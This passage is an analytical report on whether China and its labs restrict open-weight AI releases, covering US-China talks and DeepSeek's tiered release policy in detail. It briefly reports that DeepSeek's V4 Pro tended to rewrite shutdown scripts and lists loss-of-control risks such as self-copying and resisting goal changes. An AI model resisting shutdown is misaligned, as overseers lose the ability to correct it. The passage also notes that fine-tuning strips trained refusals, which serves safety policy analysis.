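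Arcesati, in the DigiChina forum, leaves open whether the talk of export controls comes from concern about safety or from fear of losing know-how. The reported agenda of the consultations supports the second explanation more. Officials asked about foreign buyers, foreign investors, chip designs and leaks to outsiders, which have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. Earlier measures also fit this explanation. In April the state planner ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese founders, and in June the authorities tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese technology.

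Some evidence supports the second motive, mostly from reactions to Anthropic's Mythos. Two Reuters sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. State media voiced similar fears. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the security company 360, said China needs its own Mythos. His company sells security products to the government, so he has a commercial reason to say this.

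These people were worried about an American model that China could not obtain, and restricting Chinese models would not protect anyone from it. Zhou called for more capability. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) connects Mythos with export controls more directly. The consultancy thinks Beijing saw Washington deciding who could use such a model and wanted a similar power over its own companies' models. Officials could use that power for safety, but also to win concessions or keep an advantage.

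Outsiders mention political control most often as a motive, but Webster considers it unlikely to trigger restraint. He points out that surveillance makes mass persuasion traceable and that Chinese developers already train some political discipline into the weights. Users could presumably fine-tune this away, but that would not help them escape the surveillance.

The best evidence for the fourth motive, fear of loss of control, is Xi's closing sentence. None of the measures the anonymous sources described would address loss of control, because they all concern who gets a model, not how it behaves. If officials were acting on that fear, they would more likely begin with tests of autonomy and shutdown before release.

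### Forecasts of a crackdown

Analysts disagree more about what would change Beijing's attitude than about the attitude itself. Webster expects officials to curb releases only if they see security risks that they cannot reduce in other ways and that outweigh the economic and diplomatic benefits. For each possible trigger, he finds reasons for them to delay.

Webster argues that China was already vulnerable to American cyber sabotage and espionage, so a new model mainly changes the form of the threat. He also says the attacker matters as much as the model. Anthropic was able to find serious flaws using Mythos because it had skilled staff and a lot of computing power. An open model would add to the danger only if someone already had the skills, hardware and desire to attack China and needed only a better model. Webster isn't sure whether such people exist, but he thinks Beijing might worry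 about its reputation if a Chinese model caused a disaster abroad, and compares this to the blame China received over Covid.

A demonstration that AI can help create a new pathogen might alarm leaders more. Even then, Webster expects them to consider filtering training data and teaching models to refuse dangerous requests before they ban releases. He thinks Chinese officials might find these safeguards good enough, but he does not judge whether they are. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that trained refusals would not be enough.

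His last argument is that China benefits from being second, because new dangers should appear first in American models and give Beijing some time to react. This works for dangers that show up in hosted models soon after launch, but less well for those that arise only after people download a model and remove its safeguards. The leading American labs don't publish their best weights, so those dangers would probably appear first in a Chinese model.

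Others expect Beijing to act sooner. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post in July that open models were approaching the cyber and biological risks of Mythos. He said China might then make the same calculation as the United States and find the models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form" (Shen, 2026).

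This forecast had a partial test in August, when Beijing did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at exploit writing. This counts against the idea that a certain level of hacking ability automatically triggers a ban. But officials may not have known how capable the model was, since the independent results came out after the weights. It is still unclear what Beijing would do if it had such results before a release.

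Most of the remaining forecasts fall between a ban and no change. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China reads Xi's speech as a sign that China is not ready to give up open source, because the models give it a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. But she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish (DigiChina). The July essay *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (The Wire China, 2026) argues that limits may now be necessary, though openness has so far suited both the industry and the government.

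The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites Sheehan's view that open source has too many political advantages for the Communist Party to abandon. That argument is strongest against closing every model. Beijing could hold back one or two of the most capable models each year and keep most of the advantages, because most downloads are of much smaller models.

Webster is wary of the question because he suspects that people waiting for a crackdown may be mistaken about what Chinese leaders want. He sees a similar mistake in the years foreign scholars spent asking why China had not democratised as it grew richer.

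### Open weights in the US-China talks

Beijing would find it easier to restrict its labs if Washington accepted limits too, and in spring 2026 the two governments seemed likely to discuss open weights. Before President Trump visited Beijing in May, the Wall Street Journal reported that AI talks might cover misuse of powerful open-source tools by non-state actors, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*. Neither government confirmed this agenda. A June essay, *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026), called open-weight models an unusually promising subject for cooperation if both sides acted in good faith.

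After the May summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). Taken literally, Bessent's aim rules out publishing the weights of any model the protocol covers, because a publisher cannot choose who downloads them. In July, a preview of the autumn meetings still listed open-source risks among the topics (Li, 2026, *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*).

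By autumn the subject had dropped out of what officials said in public:

- On 20 September Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gives AI a single sentence and names no topics. Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg).
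- At the White House summit that week, the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel (Slashdot, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026).
- On 10 November, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

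After Shenzhen, Trump said the two countries had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, Thorbecke wrote in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

None of these measures is specific to open weights. Officials may still have discussed open weights in private, and a one-sentence account doesn't show whether they did. Testing before release is the most relevant measure, because a lab cannot recall open weights if a later test goes badly. But exchanging test methods would not oblige either country to act on the results.

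The two governments also have different complaints. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that the Trump administration objects to Chinese open-weight models because they are Chinese, not because they are open. Over the summer, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on them, and the consultant Paul Triolo warned that Chinese retaliation could wreck the planned dialogue (CTV News, *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*). If the same administration asked China to stop publishing weights, Beijing could reasonably suspect it of trying to remove cheap competitors.

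A joint limit on open releases would also hurt Chinese companies far more than the leading American ones, which already keep their best models closed, so Washington would probably have to offer something in return. Roytburg reports that looser controls on advanced chips were among Xi's main requests in September. But cheaper access to chips would also help Chinese labs train stronger models.

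## What Chinese labs decide to keep closed

Beijing had not publicly blocked any release of weights by early December 2026, so as far as outsiders can tell, Chinese labs chose for themselves which models to keep closed. If labs reliably held back dangerous models on their own, a government would have less need to intervene. When labs kept models closed in 2025, they did so mostly to sell them. In the summer of 2026, some began delaying or altering models on safety grounds, but they still published them.

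### Closed and delayed models in 2025 and 2026

Alibaba has published more models than any other Chinese lab, but for most of this period it kept its best ones closed. It offered Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max that September only as hosted models, while releasing the weights of smaller ones. It also released the weights of its video models Wan 2.1 and 2.2, but began keeping its newest video models closed with Wan 2.5. It did not open a Max-class model until Qwen3.8 in August 2026.

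| Lab | What it held back | What it published | Likely reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max and Wan 2.5 in 2025 | Smaller Qwen models, then Qwen3.8 | Revenue |
| ByteDance | Its main Doubao models | Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model | Revenue |
| MiniMax | Its Hailuo video models in 2025 | The language models M1 and M2 | Revenue |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 for about two weeks, K3.1 Pro for 12 days | Both, K3.1 Pro with weaker exploit writing | Unclear for the delays, safety for the weakening |
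| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, until security partners had tried it | GLM-5.3 | Safety |

The revenue entries are inferences from what the companies sell. A lab that charges for its best model has little reason to give it to competing hosts, and video models are expensive enough to run that many customers would rather pay per clip. If the labs fail to make money from open weights, as Meinhardt and colleagues thought they might, they will keep more models closed, whether or not those models are dangerous.

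GLM-5.3 shows that delaying a release may achieve little. Z.ai gave defenders early access and finished its safety evaluations before publishing the model, which wrote exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The delay gave defenders a head start but did not ultimately keep the model from attackers.

Moonshot went further by weakening K3.1 Pro before release. Alibaba and Tencent have since announced they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks so that publishing the weights is less risky, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). This lets a lab still release its model and keep its reputation for openness. But users may be able to restore the ability by fine-tuning, and a lab that removes too much will make its model worse at the ordinary programming customers want.

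### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

DeepSeek has written the most explicit rule for deciding when to keep weights private. It posted a 12-page "AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" on its website on the evening of 3 December 2026. 观察者网 noticed that the file was gone by the next day, though users had saved copies. The reason is unknown, and DeepSeek may just be revising the text, so the removal doesn't show that it has abandoned the policy. But the removal does make it harder to hold the company to a particular version.

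The policy covers four kinds of risk:

- Cyberattacks, meaning the ability to launch them on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological risks, meaning help with designing, obtaining, spreading or using a weapon.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that could sway large populations or people who make very important decisions.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

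The last category includes models that copy themselves, seek power, resist changes to their goals or build other AI systems on their own, according to Beijing News reporter 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*.

In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask, in order, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. 刘 reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to do so.

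The third question has different answers for hosted models and published weights, so DeepSeek assesses the two separately. Approval for its website or API doesn't carry over to the weights. Every model intended for open release must also go through the four sets of tests without service-side safeguards.

The evaluators then compare the model with the strongest downloadable models and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled access. Based on this comparison, they place the model in one of three tiers in each area.

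| Tier | Compared with other models in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Matches or passes the strongest open-weight model, but is below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without service-side safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
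| L3 | Matches or passes the closed frontier | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable, and the margin is the gap between that level and the risk left after safeguards. 程 reports that the company should prefer safeguards for L2 models that still work after release. That favours filtering the training data over adding refusals, because fine-tuning quickly removes refusals.

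For each risk, DeepSeek has to record how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, how uncertain its estimate is and why, what the release adds to existing risk, and what it adds cumulatively. The cumulative estimate could reveal the gradual build-up of risk that marginal-risk reasoning misses.

DeepSeek will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技.

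An AI ethics committee of at least seven people oversees the policy, with a chair and two vice-chairs. Its members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the committee as newly established and says it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be organisationally independent of those that manage releases, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*.

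The policy also relies on licences and acceptable-use terms that cover the four risks. DeepSeek usually uses the MIT licence, which forbids no particular use, so the company would have to add separate terms or change the licence. A criminal with a private copy could ignore either.

### One model in three tiers

Suppose that DeepSeek finishes a model with the following scores, all invented, where a higher number means a more dangerous ability.

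| Area | New model | Strongest open model | Closed frontier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 58 | 45 | 75 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 40 | 52 | 60 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 71 | 63 | 70 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 25 | 38 | 55 | L1 |

The new model averages 48.5, just below the open models' average of 49.5, so an overall ranking would make it L1 and let DeepSeek publish it after an ordinary assessment. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek instead classifies each area separately, which identifies the model's unusual skill at manipulation.

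DeepSeek cannot publish the harmless parts of a weights file and withhold the rest, so the model's highest tier in any area applies to the whole release. DeepSeek would have to show a safety margin for manipulation, reduce that ability, or offer the model only as a hosted service. Training the model to be slightly less persuasive, lowering its score from 71 to 69, would move it to L2 for manipulation. This would hardly reduce the danger, but DeepSeek could then publish the weights without documenting a margin.

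The middle tier, L2, can also be very narrow. On GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. If DeepSeek used that test alone to grade biology, L2 would cover only scores of 91% or 92%, and a small measurement error could move a model from L1 to L3.

### How other labs' releases move the limits

DeepSeek compares each model with whatever is available at the time, so a model can change tier while its weights stay the same. The table illustrates this with two hypothetical models. It shows how DeepSeek would have classified them in the summer of 2026 if it had graded cyber risk only by ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing, and had put the closed frontier at 57%, Mythos Preview's score, or higher.

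| Strongest open model | Its score | A model scoring 30% | A model scoring 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from June | 21–24% | L2 | L2 |
| Kimi K3, from late July | 32% | L1 | L2 |
| GLM-5.3, from August | 52–61% | L1 | L1 |

In about two months, both models would have gone from needing a red-line analysis to needing only the ordinary assessment, without DeepSeek having to make either of them safer.

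Only a release that beats the strongest open model raises the L1 ceiling, so DeepSeek's own L1 models cannot raise it. Any other lab could still raise it, even one with no safety policy. If DeepSeek held back a dangerous model and a competitor then published a stronger one, DeepSeek could release its own as L1. A cautious lab might therefore delay a dangerous capability by only a few months, and each lab has a reason to wait for another to release first.

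A model's level also changes as the closed frontier moves. A model scoring 60% would have counted as L3 against Mythos Preview in April, but as L2 once Mythos 5 had scored 78%. If closed labs slow down, however, DeepSeek will reach the frontier sooner and face its own strictest rule earlier. 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January for safety reasons.

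One reasonable argument for letting the lower limit move is that once people can download GLM-5.3, withholding a model that is worse at writing exploits protects almost nobody. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models before release.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, a small model can score below a huge one and still make a dangerous ability available on far more machines. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model that came close to Kimi K3 would run on a gaming computer, while K3 needs a server. Second, DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only for models rated L2 or higher. If the strongest open model has crossed a red line, another model that crosses it but scores slightly lower would be L1, and nobody would have to check it against that line. The ordinary assessment might catch such a model, but DeepSeek has not published a fixed level at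 which the assessment must do so.

### The framework behind the red lines

DeepSeek took its red lines from version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Researchers who work with the framework also use "yellow lines", lower levels that serve as early warnings. DeepSeek uses five kinds of red line across its four areas, 观察者网 reports, and defines the risk along three dimensions:

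1. The deployment environment, or where the model runs and what it can reach.
2. The threat source, or who or what might cause the harm.
3. The enabling capability, or what the model can do to make the harm possible.

If DeepSeek hosts a model that can plan an attack on a power grid, it can cut the model's access to hacking tools, check customers' identities and close suspicious accounts. These measures reduce the risk from the environment and the attacker without changing the model. Once DeepSeek publishes the weights, it controls neither, because anyone can connect the model to any tool. A red-line analysis of open weights should therefore assume a capable attacker and a permissive environment, which leaves the model's ability as the only source of risk that DeepSeek can still reduce.

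The framework covers frontier models in general, while Concordia AI's separate guidelines, written with Z.ai staff, deal directly with open weights. The guidelines treat fine-tuning the model for harm as a necessary test before release. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe only tests with service-side safeguards switched off, which measure what the weights can do when released but not what an attacker could add by training them. DeepSeek could add fine-tuning attacks to its tests without changing the tiers.

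Concordia AI helped write the red lines, drafted the open-weight guidelines and carried out the evaluation of V4 Pro that DeepSeek commissioned. A second evaluator would make any gaps in Concordia's methods easier to notice.

V4 Pro would probably have been L1 in every area, because Concordia found that its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open models. Its tendency to rewrite shutdown scripts would not by itself have raised its tier, since the tiers compare abilities, but DeepSeek would have had to weigh it in the ordinary assessment. If GLM-5.3 had been DeepSeek's model, it would have been at least L2 for cyberattacks and would have needed the committee's approval.

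### Who could make DeepSeek keep to it

DeepSeek writes the rule, runs most of the tests and appoints the committee, and it can change any of these. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, the company relies on expert judgement, sets no numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. Without numerical limits, two honest committees could look at the same results and disagree about whether a margin was sufficient. The committee has to include people from the product team but no outsiders, and no regulator has to approve its decisions.

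程 reports that DeepSeek promises to use the model card for each release to confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, and to summarise the test results, the main conclusions and its reasons for publishing. Independent testers could then repeat some of the tests and challenge the model's tier. They could learn much less about a model that DeepSeek held back, because it might never get a card.

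Chinese reporters have questioned whether a company will follow its own rule when safety conflicts with profit. In the top tier, L3, the two may not conflict. DeepSeek could charge most for a model that matches the closed frontier, so withholding the weights might increase its revenue. This makes it more believable that DeepSeek would hold back an L3 model, but harder to know whether safety was the reason. The conflict is sharper at L2, where a lab most wants to publish because its model has just beaten every other open model.

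L3 may also rarely matter for now, because most DeepSeek models will be L1 or L2 as long as open models trail closed ones by some months. A DeepSeek model could still reach L3 in a single area.

Despite its weaknesses, the policy would make DeepSeek decide whether to release a model while it still holds the only copies, when refusing can still keep the weights closed. Its separate tests for published weights also improve on judging a model by its hosted version. Other developers' self-written policies leave a lot out too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored those of twelve developers against established risk-management practice and found that a company adopting the best features of them all would reach only 54%. That was three times the median score, which works out to about 18%.

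DeepSeek's policy is unusual among Chinese labs. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve earlier policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and none is from a Chinese lab.

### What the labs had promised before

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories agreed to define intolerable risks, publish a safety framework, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. They also agreed to protect unreleased weights from theft. The commitments do not set a level of ability above which a company must keep a model's weights private, but a signatory could set one through its thresholds.

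In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic AI Safety Commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers, set up safety teams and be more open about their safety work. A company can keep these promises and still publish a model of any strength, so long as it tests the model and describes its precautions.

DeepSeek's policy is more demanding because it names conditions under which the company must not publish. The Chinese government could turn those conditions into law through the licence that its October draft would require for the largest models. Officials could ask licence applicants for the model's tier and red-line analysis. They would have to apply the same rule to every lab, because otherwise the least cautious lab would keep raising the L1 ceiling for the others.
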